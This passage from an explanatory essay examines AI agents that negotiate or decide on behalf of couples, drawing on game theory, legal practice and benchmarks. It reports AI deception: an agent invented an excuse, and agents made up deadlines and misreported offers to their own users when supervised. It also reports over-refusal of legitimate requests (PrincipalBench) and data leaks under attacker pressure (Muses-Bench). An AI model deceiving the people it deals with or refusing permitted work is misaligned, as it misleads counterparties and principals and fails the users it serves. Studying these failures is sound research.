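$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 7 + \frac{4\delta}{1-\delta}$$

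which holds when δ is at least 1/3. A little affection lowers the bar further. For equal weights below a third, the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 3α)/(3 − α), so with weights of 0.2 the future has to count for only one seventh as much as the present.

People who share a home negotiate often and usually expect to keep doing so. δ is surely far above a third for decisions such as who cooks or whose parents to visit. It is lower for a decision that is unlikely to come up again, such as selling the family home, and it may be close to zero for a couple about to separate. The argument also depends on the agents remembering earlier rounds, because otherwise they cannot retaliate. They must also be able to tell hard bargaining from an honest "no", or they will retaliate when the other side has done nothing wrong.

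### What divorce lawyers learned

Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that lawyers can help clients cooperate as well as make their quarrels worse. Two clients in a dispute may both want to cooperate but fear that the other will take advantage. A lawyer who handles many cases has a reputation, and one known for cooperating will not give that up to win a single client a little more. Hiring such a lawyer therefore shows the other side that it is safe to cooperate. If the other client hires a combative lawyer, the first can still switch to one before the case begins. This works only if each side can see whom the other has hired and the lawyers value their reputations more than any one client's fee. Gilson and Mnookin thought family law was a promising setting because specialists in the same area deal with each other repeatedly.

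Rachel Croson and Mnookin tested the idea in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (1997). They gave people a dispute with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. People who could choose between a cooperative and a combative lawyer cooperated more than people who played the dilemma directly, although some still chose to fight. The result supports the reasoning about incentives, but it is weaker evidence about divorce, because the players had no history with each other and no reason to want revenge.

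Collaborative law turned the same idea into a contract. Stuart Webb, a family lawyer in Minnesota, started the practice in 1990. Each spouse has their own lawyer, and all four sign an agreement to share relevant information and settle out of court. If the talks fail and either spouse goes to court, both lawyers must withdraw. Neither lawyer can then earn anything from a trial, and each spouse has to pay a new lawyer to start again, which gives the spouses a reason to keep talking.

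The Colorado Bar Association's ethics committee objected to the withdrawal rule in 2007, finding that a lawyer who agrees with the other side to withdraw if the talks fail has a conflict of interest that a client cannot waive. The American Bar Association's committee disagreed later that year, reasoning that a client who understands the arrangement can consent to it. Critics also worry that the rule hurts the poorer spouse more, because a husband who can easily afford a second lawyer can threaten to end the talks, knowing that his wife can't afford one. In the profession's own surveys, well over four fifths of cases settle, but couples who sign such an agreement were probably more likely to settle anyway.

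An AI model used by millions of people could have a reputation, and Ben could learn that Ana's agent runs on a model known for fair dealing. But he would not see the private instructions she had given it. The withdrawal rule would also have little force, since if Ana's agent withdrew, she could replace it within a minute at almost no cost. To imitate collaborative law, the couple would have to give themselves something else to lose if talks broke down, perhaps by agreeing that both agents would then delete all their work. They would also have to let each other read their agents' instructions.

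### Founders who skip the argument

Avoiding hard bargaining can also be a mistake. In *The First Deal* (2017), Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman studied how the founders of more than 500 start-ups divided their shares. About a third of the teams split them equally. These teams had more trouble raising money from outside investors, especially if they had agreed on the split quickly.

An equal split probably doesn't drive investors away by itself. Hellmann and Wasserman explain the pattern mainly by selection: founders who would rather shake hands than discuss who is contributing more may avoid other difficult conversations too, and investors may notice. If so, making founders have the conversation might help them, but telling them to split unequally would not. Two advocate agents could at least raise the awkward questions, such as what happens to the shares of someone who leaves after six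 months. Cofounders may also care about each other less than partners do, so they are more likely to be below the caring weight at which softness needs no correction.

AI agents also tend to split things equally. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents draw on a shared stock of materials for their own private projects. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then bought what they wanted at the same time. If together they asked for more of something than there was, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds, and the researchers ran 720 games with three models. They used only problems that each model could solve alone when given all the information.

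Pairs still fell short of the best joint result. When the two sides' goals conflicted strongly, agents that could talk achieved 63.2 percent of the possible joint reward, against 18.0 percent for agents that couldn't. When the goals were fully compatible, agents that could talk still achieved only 87.2 percent. The agents stuck to early proposals, lost track of what they had promised, and chose equal shares when uneven ones would have produced more in total. For two of the three models, wiping one agent's memory between rounds lowered the share of rounds that reached the best result by 6 to 8 percentage points. These were not the strongest models even in early 2026, and newer ones may coordinate better. But the shortfall when goals were compatible comes from having two agents at all, and is separate from any loss caused by hard bargaining.

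### Warm agents reached more deals

The largest test of bargaining styles in AI agents was a competition. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in role-plays about the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. There were 180,098 negotiations, including a preliminary round about a used table. A language model gave each set of instructions two scores from 0 to 100, one for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and one for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs).

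Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warm agents earned more for themselves than cold ones, created more joint value and left the other side more satisfied. But the advantage came from reaching agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents lost much of their advantage to deadlocks.

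That pattern is less reassuring for Ben than the headline. Two strangers who can't agree on a chair go home without a deal, but Ana and Ben will end up living somewhere whatever their agents do. If they would have reached an agreement anyway, warmth can't help Ben much by preventing deadlock, and the finding that the firmer agent does better within a deal still applies. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however coldly the other treats it. A partner with no income of their own may be in that position.

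The competition also didn't assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones, so some of the benefit could have come from skill. And the satisfaction scores came from AI agents. In a separate check, such scores correlated with human ratings at 0.576, which is a fair match, but a person could still feel hurt by something an agent would accept.

### The people with weaker agents didn't notice

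Nobody in the competition had to live with the outcome. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real life because its agents traded real belongings between coworkers. For one week in December 2025, the agents represented 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person had a $100 budget, and the agents then bargained without checking back with them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

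The company ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent.

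Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. People could see their own deals but not what a better agent would have achieved.

A couple would have the same difficulty. Suppose Ana pays for the best model through her job and Ben uses a free one. Each bargain about money or weekends might go slightly her way and still look reasonable to Ben. Unlike a buyer of ping-pong balls, he lives with the results, so he may notice eventually. But he might blame Ana's stubbornness or his own bad luck. Using the same model for both would remove this source of unfairness and is easy to do.

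The bargaining style people asked for mattered much less. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, because they were dealing with coworkers, while others asked for low opening bids. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on sale prices once Anthropic accounted for people's own asking prices. With 69 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Style did matter in the competition, but people there wrote and refined detailed strategies, while these participants had made only brief requests in an interview.

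In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told an agent what they liked to read. The company re-ran each market dozens of times and similarly found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. This gives some support to treating the choice of model like the choice of lawyer. If a couple wants gentle bargaining, choosing a gentle model may be more reliable than telling an agent to be gentle.

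The book swap also measured how well the agents knew their principals. Participants ranked ten books, and the researchers checked whether the agent could guess which book in each pair the participant had ranked higher. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good after a five-minute chat, and it is good enough for choosing a summer read. But an agent that understood Ben's feelings about leaving his friends no better than this should not negotiate about them. His agent could learn more from months of conversation, but it would still need to ask him how much he cares about Ana's side of the decision.

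One agent in the office market also made up an excuse. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with someone's dog, it explained its slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place, though nobody had moved. This was funny between coworkers, but if Ana's agent invented a reason why she had not answered Ben, he would know at once that it was false and might suspect that the lie came from her.

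### Six ways to let a principal down

The office experiments measured prices and satisfaction, while Li and Shi (2026) tested loyalty in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 cases in which an agent receives a private briefing from its principal and then talks to somebody who may want something different. They distinguish six kinds of failure. Most of their cases involve outsiders such as buyers and vendors, so the examples here adapt them to Ana and Ben.

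| Failure | What the agent does | How it might look if the agent is Ana's |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveals a fact it should withhold | Tells Ben the lowest salary she would accept |
| Capitulation | Gives up her position under pressure | Turns down the job because Ben says he is too upset to discuss it |
| Posture | Hints that she will give way | Tells Ben she "mostly just wants this settled" |
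| Authoring | Puts the leak or concession in a document | Drafts an email to Ben that includes her private limit |
| Moderation | Mishandles a third person's secrets | Tells Ben which friend advised her to go |
| Sanity | Refuses her own reasonable request | Won't write an apology to Ben, because it would weaken her position |

The last failure is over-refusal, or declining a request that the person was entitled to have granted. Li and Shi included it because a test that counted only leaks would give a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything.

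Li and Shi tested 13 models. Nine failed their principals in less than 20 percent of runs, three failed in more than half, almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests, and one was in between. On new cases written later, the over-refusing models leaked in 1 percent of runs but wrongly refused a request in 82 percent. The better group leaked in 18 percent and wrongly refused in 9 percent. Li and Shi also tried giving models seven written rules and training smaller models to imitate a well-behaved larger one. Both methods reduced either leaking or refusing but increased the other, and neither produced a model that did well on both.

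*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) applied a stricter test, scoring 17 models with downloadable weights on the legal duties of a human agent, including staying within the authority granted and keeping the principal's secrets. The scenarios ranged from refunds to disputes between roommates. The models broke at least one duty in 48 percent of the agreements they reached. Liu also wrote simple rule-following agents for comparison. One careful agent captured 70 percent of the available gain, but captured none of it when Liu added a single sentence in which it stated its principal's limit. Another agent never conceded anything, and its counterparty walked out in 97 percent of scenarios.

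Both of those last results follow from how Liu programmed the other side, which always exploited a limit once it learned it and left after repeated impossible demands. A car dealer might behave like that, but Ben wouldn't if he cares about Ana enough. If she tells him the least she could live with, he may offer her more because of it. People who care about each other normally reach agreement partly by doing some of the things these benchmarks count as disloyalty. Ana might be delighted, for example, if her agent let Ben know that she was flexible. An agent can only tell whether such a hint is a betrayal or a kindness if her mandate covers it, and an agent trained to score well on loyalty tests will probably assume it is a betrayal.

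### Agents bargain harder when their user is there

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a reason to doubt that Ana could solve this by staying in the conversation and correcting the agent whenever it became too aggressive. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, and compared agents that had only a written description of their user with agents that could consult one. Another language model played the user and could give guidance at the start, answer questions during the bargaining, and approve or reject the final deal.

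Having a user present raised that side's payout by 13.7 percent on average. The gains came mostly from games about setting a single price or dividing a sum of money, where, once there is a deal, each extra dollar for one side comes from the other. In two games about dividing several kinds of goods that the players valued differently, a user's presence had no significant effect on payouts. Household decisions are usually more like those two games. Ana may care most about the start date and Ben about the trips home, so they have more to gain from finding a good trade than from pushing harder on one point.

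Misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. Agents invented deadlines, threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist, or misstated offers. In 14.3 percent of games they also misbehaved towards their own user, for example by misreporting an offer or pressing for a quick decision without reason. The misconduct was not associated with better payouts. It persisted when the user sent only neutral stock replies like "I'll leave it to you", although the payout gain then disappeared.

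The users were simulated, and the other party was an agent with no connection to them. None of the stock replies said anything like "don't push him on that", as a real partner might. Still, the finding about passive users matters for couples, because many people would probably supervise an agent at the end of a working day by approving messages without much thought. In these games, that kind of supervision gained the principal nothing, and the other side faced more bluffs and false claims. If Ana's agent made up a threat to look elsewhere, which would be a nuisance to someone selling a bicycle, Ben would hear it as Ana threatening to leave.

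### What the laboratories ask of an agent towards the other side

Developers have written rules on how an agent should treat people it doesn't represent. Anthropic's are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave and is used to train them. The January 2026 version distinguishes the model's principals from other people whose interests it should still take into account. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party "but without representing their interests". The document expressly covers negotiations with another person's agent, including another copy of Claude.

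OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company rebuilt the Model Spec, which contains its rules, around five values in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Another value is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new part of the Spec explains how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants.

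For a used car, these rules are about right. The agent may not lie to the seller, and the seller doesn't expect it to look after him. To see whether they are enough for a spouse, suppose Ana would be content to work from home most weeks but would prefer the full move. Ben's agent asks whether she has any room to compromise. Ana's agent replies, politely and truthfully, that she prefers to move and that the employer needs an answer by Friday. It has been honest and considerate without representing Ben, and it has bargained hard. If the tactic works, Ana gets 7 and Ben gets 3, and he may later find out that she would have been happy with less.

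So rules about honesty towards the other party prevent the worst of what Pan and colleagues observed, such as invented deadlines, but they permit the behaviour that produces the dilemma. The rules about how an agent treats Ana protect Ben better. Under Askell and colleagues' document, Claude should look past a request to the person's deeper goals, consider their long-term flourishing, and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. An agent that did this would ask Ana how much Ben's happiness matters to her before it sent its first message. If her caring weight in the game is above a third, the agent would then bargain softly instead of hard, because that serves her.

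That protection disappears if Ana cares little about Ben. Her agent may then bargain hard within the rules, and Ben has to rely on the skill of his own agent. OpenAI's mention of social norms might help him somewhat, since most people expect more candour from a spouse than from a car dealer. But couples differ over what they owe each other, and a model would have to guess which norms apply to Ana and Ben. Negotiation between spouses is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

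A rule written for couples could reverse the default, so that the agent would treat the partner's wellbeing as part of what its principal wants unless the principal said otherwise. It would also offer any compromise that its principal would gladly accept. Adult siblings might want this default when arranging their parent's care but not when dividing the inheritance. Cofounders dividing shares need it least, because each expects the other to bargain and can bring a lawyer to check the terms. The existing rules are nearly enough for them, as long as their agents are equally good.

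## One agent for both people

Ana and Ben could share one agent instead of bargaining through separate ones. The best reason to do so is that one agent can find gains that two advocates would miss.

Suppose Ana's new employer would hold the job for her until August. An agent bargaining for Ana might keep that quiet, because a January start puts pressure on Ben. Ben's contract runs out in July and he has been thinking about retraining, but his agent might keep that quiet too, because it makes him look easier to persuade. The two agents could argue about January for weeks without mentioning August. An agent that had heard both facts could suggest August straight away.

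A shared agent also avoids the coordination failures that Yao and colleagues found even between agents with fully compatible goals. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagined a family sharing control of a team of domestic robots instead of each person having their own. They thought people might switch only if the shared system looked attractive enough to each of them.

### From two people's wishes to one decision

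A shared agent has to learn what each person wants, decide how much each person's wishes count, rule out what it may not do or reveal, choose, and tell them what it chose. Yang and colleagues put most of this into one formula, which is the full version of the weighted sum given earlier:

$$\max_{a}\; \bigl[\, w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \cdots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N) \,\bigr] \quad \text{with } a \text{ in } \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi)$$

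| Symbol | Meaning | For Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | One possible action | Accept the job, ask for a later start, or do nothing yet |
| $i$, $N$ | A person's number in the list, and how many people there are | 1 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so $N$ is 2 |
| $U_i$ | How well the action serves person $i$, including their privacy | How Ben fares if they move |
| $C_i$ | Person $i$'s private context | What Ben told the agent when Ana was out |
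| $p_i$ | Person $i$'s level of authority | Equal, or never discussed |
| $w_i$ | The weight on person $i$, which is zero or more | Never discussed |
| $\Pi$ | The policy on whose instruction comes first and who may see what | "Neither of us spends over £500 alone" |
| $C^{\text{share}}$ | Information the agent may use for both people | Their joint calendar |
| $\mathcal{F}$ | The actions that the policy permits | Everything except, say, signing a lease |

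An agent in a shared room must first work out whether anyone is talking to it, and it can get this wrong. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) tested three fairly small models in simulated rooms with two people. One model replied to 61.9 percent of remarks that were clearly meant for the other person. The other two handled clear remarks well, but when a remark was ambiguous and the speaker was facing away from the intended listener, these models followed the direction of the speaker's head at least 85 percent of the time. If Ben says "let's just cancel it" to Ana while facing the smart speaker in the kitchen, a shared agent might cancel the removal van.

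The formula doesn't cover reporting back to each person. In Yang and colleagues' tests, each user gets a separate update about their own requests and any changes to the shared information they are allowed to see. That may be enough for an office worker, but Ben also needs to know how the agent weighed Ana's wishes against his. Otherwise he can't tell whether it is treating him fairly.

### Nobody told it how to choose

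The formula needs weights, which a couple will rarely supply. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what models do without them. In each task, a model saw two people's ratings of five options and had to recommend one. In 1,200 of the tasks, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one best for the less satisfied person. Half of these used invented ratings, and half used real people's film ratings.

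When the request did not say how to combine the ratings, all three models still picked an option in 93 to 98 percent of these cases, but their choices differed. With the invented ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total in 95.5 percent of its recommendations, compared with 43.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. With the film ratings, the figures fell to 55.6 and 26.9 percent. Repeating a request changed the choice in 8 to 20 percent of cases, depending on the model. The models could do the arithmetic, since they applied either rule perfectly when told which one to use.

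In one case, one person rated option C at 1 and the other rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. The prompt let each model choose its own method. GPT and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude recommended D. Ana and Ben could end up living in a different city depending on which company they subscribed to, without knowing that the agent had made a choice about fairness.

The problem nearly disappeared when users told the models not to settle the trade-off themselves, and to ask the user if reasonable methods gave different answers. The models then settled it in only one of 3,600 responses. They almost always explained which option each method would favour and asked which method to use. When both people had the same favourite, the models usually still recommended it, though Qwen did so in only 82.8 percent of cases.

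An agent can also ask too many questions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for when a question is necessary. If one option is best under every reading of what the group wants, the agent should act. If different readings favour different options, it should ask the question that decides between them. If no option meets the group's requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. For example, when no flat meets both the couple's rent and commuting limits, the agent should suggest relaxing a limit instead of asking Ben more about kitchens.

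GPT-6 Astra made the correct decision in 92.6 percent of 4,320 such tasks, which included choosing a flat for a group. Of its 321 mistakes, 303 came on tasks where it should simply have acted. Li and colleagues offered asking as one of the permitted responses and Du's ordinary request did not, which may explain why this looks like the opposite of Du's result. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used pairs of similar tasks, one needing intervention and the other not. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right on 76.7 percent of pairs, and on 98.3 percent when the instructions spelled out what an answer had to contain.

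### Why it can pay to exaggerate

Suppose Ana and Ben know that the agent adds up their scores out of 10. Ana's honest scores for moving, compromising and staying are still 10, 6 and 2, and Ben's are still 2, 5 and 7. Ben could instead report 0, 5 and 10. If Ana suspects this, she could report 10, 0 and 0.

| | Move | Compromise | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both are honest | 12 | 11 | 9 |
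| Total if only Ben exaggerates | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total if both exaggerate | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Ben's exaggeration gets him the result he wants. When Ana exaggerates too, the compromise that suited them both fairly well drops to last place, and the agent has a tie between Ana's least favorite option and Ben's. If Ben cares enough about Ana to want the move anyway, he has no reason to exaggerate.

One fix is to give each person 100 points to divide among the options, so that nobody gains by inflating every score. But Ben can still exaggerate how much he prefers Stay. If both people score honestly, the totals are about 70 for Move, 69 for Compromise and 61 for Stay. If Ben puts all his points on Stay, it wins with 111, against 56 for Move and 33 for Compromise.

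No other formula removes the problem entirely. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a method always gives the same result for the same inputs and can produce three or more outcomes, then either one person dictates the result or someone will sometimes do better by basing their report on what others report. With only two outcomes, the rule "move only if both say yes" ensures that neither Ana nor Ben can gain by lying, but it does so by excluding the compromise.

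An agent that watches people instead of asking them has the same difficulty, because people can also exaggerate through their actions. In a simulation by Fickinger and colleagues, a robot learned from the movements of two people. It was best for the second person to behave naturally when their tastes overlapped, but that person did better by acting misleadingly when they had nothing in common.

As a remedy, they propose that the agent learn from actions whose consequences people have to live with. If Ben tells the agent he can't bear a bedroom above 16 degrees, it could let him control the heating for a few weeks. If he was exaggerating, he would have to sleep in an uncomfortably cold room to keep up the claim. The longer people live with their own choices before the agent takes over, the less they gain by misleading it. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues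 (2020) calculated the effect for a simple vote with three voters and three options. Voters could gain by voting strategically under a third of the possible preferences when their votes had no direct consequences for them, but under only a ninth when votes did have direct consequences and voters gave these as much weight as the final result.

However, the agent needs to learn more than each person's favourite option. Ana would most like to move and Ben would most like to stay, but the agent can't tell from this that both could accept a compromise. In the first paper, the robot therefore refuses to repeat an action that a person has already chosen, so that the person reveals their second and third choices.

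This would work well for heating, chores and holidays. It would be much less useful for a move to another city, because a trial with stakes as high as the decision's would be almost the same as moving. Ben could spend a month there, but he would learn little about what his fifth winter away from his friends would be like. If the test of sincerity is spending money, the richer partner can also exaggerate more easily, because the same expense is a smaller sacrifice for them.

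### Agreeing because they disagree

Ana and Ben may also disagree about what will happen. Suppose they are putting savings into a friend's café. Ana gives it a 70 percent chance of success and Ben gives it 30 percent. The agent proposes that Ana will decide their next big question if the café succeeds and Ben will if it fails. Each of them then expects a 70 percent chance of deciding, so both prefer this to tossing a coin.

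Critch and Russell proved that an agent serving people with different beliefs generally has to make bets of this kind, if it is to leave no plan unused that everyone would have preferred at the start. When people share the same beliefs, an older theorem by John Harsanyi lets the agent keep fixed weights. When they don't, each person's weight has to change with how well they predicted what the agent has seen:

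$$\text{new weight on person } i \;\propto\; w_i \times P_i(\text{what the agent has seen})$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that person $i$ gave in advance. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, the café's success changes the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. If three such ventures succeed, and each person gives the same probability every time, Ana ends up with about 93 percent of the weight.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake of unknown colour. Two people each value the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90 percent sure it will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure it will be green. Giving the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each in advance, while splitting it is worth 20. No agent with fixed weights can match this. Whatever the colour, such an agent gives one person the whole cake if the other's weight is below a third of the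 total, and splits the cake if both weights are above a third.

But the gain exists only in their predictions. Whatever colour the cake is, the bet produces a total of 30 and a split produces 40. Likewise, Ana's and Ben's real chances of deciding their next big question add up to 100 percent, not 140. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious. The best-known example comes from Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, who imagined two men agreeing to a duel because each was confident of winning. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes how differences in belief and taste "cancel out" in such cases and create a misleading consensus.

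An agent can't satisfy both sides of this argument. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that when people disagree about the facts, a group can't follow a single set of beliefs and values and also respect every unanimous preference unless one person dictates its decisions. Critch and Russell avoid that by keeping each person's beliefs separate and letting the weight given to each person change. The alternative is to overrule some agreements as spurious, which *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) does by limiting the unanimity requirement to people with common tastes.

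Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that each person already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Most couples won't yet know each other's beliefs that well, so the agent should first find out why they differ. Ana may have seen the café's accounts, while Ben has seen how busy the street is on a Monday. Two people can also agree while each lacks information the other has. Suppose exactly one of three flats has damp. Ana has learned that it isn't the first, and Ben that it isn't the second. Each gives the third flat a 50 percent chance of being the damp one, so they agree, but together they know enough to be certain that it is. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses the same problem with racehorses and calls it "complementary ignorance". A shared agent is well placed to notice this problem if both people allow it to use what they said.

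If the disagreement persists, the agent can offer a bet, but it should be open about the fact that it is a bet. Cofounders already make such bets when they agree to give someone extra shares if sales reach a target. Between partners, the idea is harder to accept, and Ben probably wouldn't be happy with a 7 percent say because he was wrong about three cafés. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the arrangement relies on people honouring it after the bets are settled.

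### Tests with a boss in them

Muses-Bench, which accompanies Yang and colleagues' formula, is the largest test of shared agents. Its November 2026 version covers 26 models and three kinds of office task.

In the first task, several people give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a project stopped, while an engineer wants to continue it and blog about the progress. The model has to choose which instructions to follow based on people's authority and the company's goals, then carry them out correctly. In another task, the model guards confidential information such as salaries. It should answer the head of personnel and refuse the engineer, who may fake permission or apply pressure. In the last task, the model has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. Sometimes people reveal their availability only if asked.

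| What the test measures | Median of 26 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the right instructions | 79.4 | 97.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Carrying them out | 80.1 | 93.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Keeping information from people without permission | 92.3 | 100.0 (GPT-5.2) |
| Helping people who have permission | 76.5 | 97.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Arranging the meeting | 50.8 | 80.1 (GLM-5.3) |

GLM-5.3 had the best overall average, at 90.5, while the median model averaged about 74. Caution and helpfulness often conflicted. GPT-5.2 had a perfect privacy score but scored only 61.2 for helping people with permission. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most helpful model and had the lowest privacy score, 77.3.

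Nearly all the models became less accurate when users' instructions conflicted. GLM-5.3's accuracy in carrying out instructions fell from 94.2 to 91.2 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on, with most of the decline usually in the first six rounds. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. This decline matters for a couple like Ana and Ben because Ben, though unlikely to fake a permission slip, might well ask about Ana's plans ten times in an evening.

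Yang and colleagues also checked whether having several users was itself the cause. For meetings, it largely was. When one organiser who had everyone's calendars was the only person talking, four models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often with the same constraints. For privacy, the results were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell three times as far with other users present as when it was alone with the same attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing with other users present, but leaked in 32 percent of conversations when alone with the attacker.

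The scenarios are synthetic, and other language models play the users in the privacy and meeting tasks. Using a weaker model as the simulated user lowered meeting success by 3 to 28 points. Newer models may do better. The main limitation for Ana and Ben is that two of the tasks come with an answer to the question they find hardest, because the researchers gave every employee a level of authority and every secret a list of people who may see it. The researchers describe the ranking of employees as part of the test setup, not a recommendation. The meeting task, on which the models did worst, is the closest to a household because it gives required attendees equal weight, but everyone in it wants the meeting to happen.

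### The person who set it up

Even without a ranking, an agent may favour one person. No published study appears to have tested whether an assistant shared by disagreeing partners follows the more insistent person, the account holder or whoever speaks first. Yang and colleagues warned about forceful wording but did not test their prediction. Related studies, however, suggest several ways that influence could become unequal.

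Tests may encourage developers to favour the account holder. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,152 short audio scenes with several speakers, and some of the scenes are set in homes. In one type of scene, someone asks the assistant to do something that another speaker has control over, perhaps because that speaker owns the account. The assistant passes if it respects that speaker's decision, or checks with them if they are undecided. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 79.2 percent of these scenes in English, and many other models did much worse. This standard is sensible for a bank account, but less so for a kitchen assistant that happens to be registered in Ana's name.

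Setting up the system is another source of power. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 families in Taiwan about energy use and smart-home devices. Fathers more often configured the technology, mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed, and children negotiated from a weaker position. An air conditioner set to switch off at 2 a.m. saves energy but is a nuisance if a child is still awake. Earlier researchers called the people who set up such systems "pilots" and the people who live with the settings "passengers". If Ben writes the shared agent's standing instructions, his preferences become the household's rules, and Ana has to ask for exceptions.

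Models may also treat people differently because of who they seem to be. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tested this with disputes over parenting time under Czech family law. One model gave a relocating parent more time with the child when the parent was named Eve than when the parent was named Adam, but it favoured Adam when the parent had a history of alcohol abuse. Many of the suggested splits were equal or nearly equal. In Muses-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became 6.7 points less accurate when junior employees held the highest authority, which suggests that it partly followed job titles despite instructions to ignore them. A household agent might similarly assume that whoever earns more has more authority.

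Developers can replace these hidden preferences with an explicit tie-break, but a bad one is easy to write. *MAP* (2025), a system for people who share a space, includes a care robot instructed to serve residents in alphabetical order when their needs conflict, so Ana would always come before Ben. Its thermostat example is better, because the roommates agreed on a normal temperature in advance.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) gives people three ways to resolve a conflict when no one outranks the others: they can agree, follow a policy they chose earlier, or go to an arbiter they all accept. The protocol is for separate agents working together, for example on a family trip, but the same options apply to two people with one agent. If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the protocol freezes the disputed part of the plan.

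A freeze is a good default for a lease or a large payment, since it stops either person from committing both of them. But it doesn't treat them equally when a deadline is approaching. If Ana's offer expires on Friday and the agent does nothing until they agree, Ben gets to stay without having to persuade Ana. So the couple needs to decide in advance what happens when time runs out, and the agent should tell them early that waiting favours one of them. Cofounders may already have an answer in their voting shares, and siblings may have one in a parent's power of attorney, but most couples have no such arrangement.

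## The agent as a neutral mediator

A mediator agent doesn't need a way to break ties, because it doesn't make decisions. Its job is to help Ana and Ben have a better conversation than they would have had alone.

Human mediators have served as neutral parties in family disputes for decades and have written standards for the role. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) drew up the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) with the American Bar Association. The standards are binding only if a court or regulator adopts them. They were written for human mediators and mention AI only as one of the tools a mediator might use.

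### From the first call to the signature

Under these standards, mediation starts before the two people sit down together. The mediator explains the process, screens for abuse, and meets each person separately to find out whether they can speak freely and decide for themselves. Both people then sign an agreement to mediate, which includes the rules on confidentiality.

Next, each person gives their account. In *Renegotiating Family Relationships* (2012), the psychologist and mediator Robert Emery describes a married couple, Sheila and John, whose accounts conflict. Sheila says she spent years preparing to leave a cold husband who took no interest in their children. John says he hurried home from work every day to see the children and was stunned when his wife walked out. Emery suggests that in such cases there may be no single truth to find. A mediator can still help the two of them settle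 what happens next without finding one.

Mediators often also meet privately with each person. Ben might say in one of these meetings that he could stand two years in the new city but not a lifetime. The mediator can't tell Ana this without his permission, but can ask whether he would like to tell her himself.

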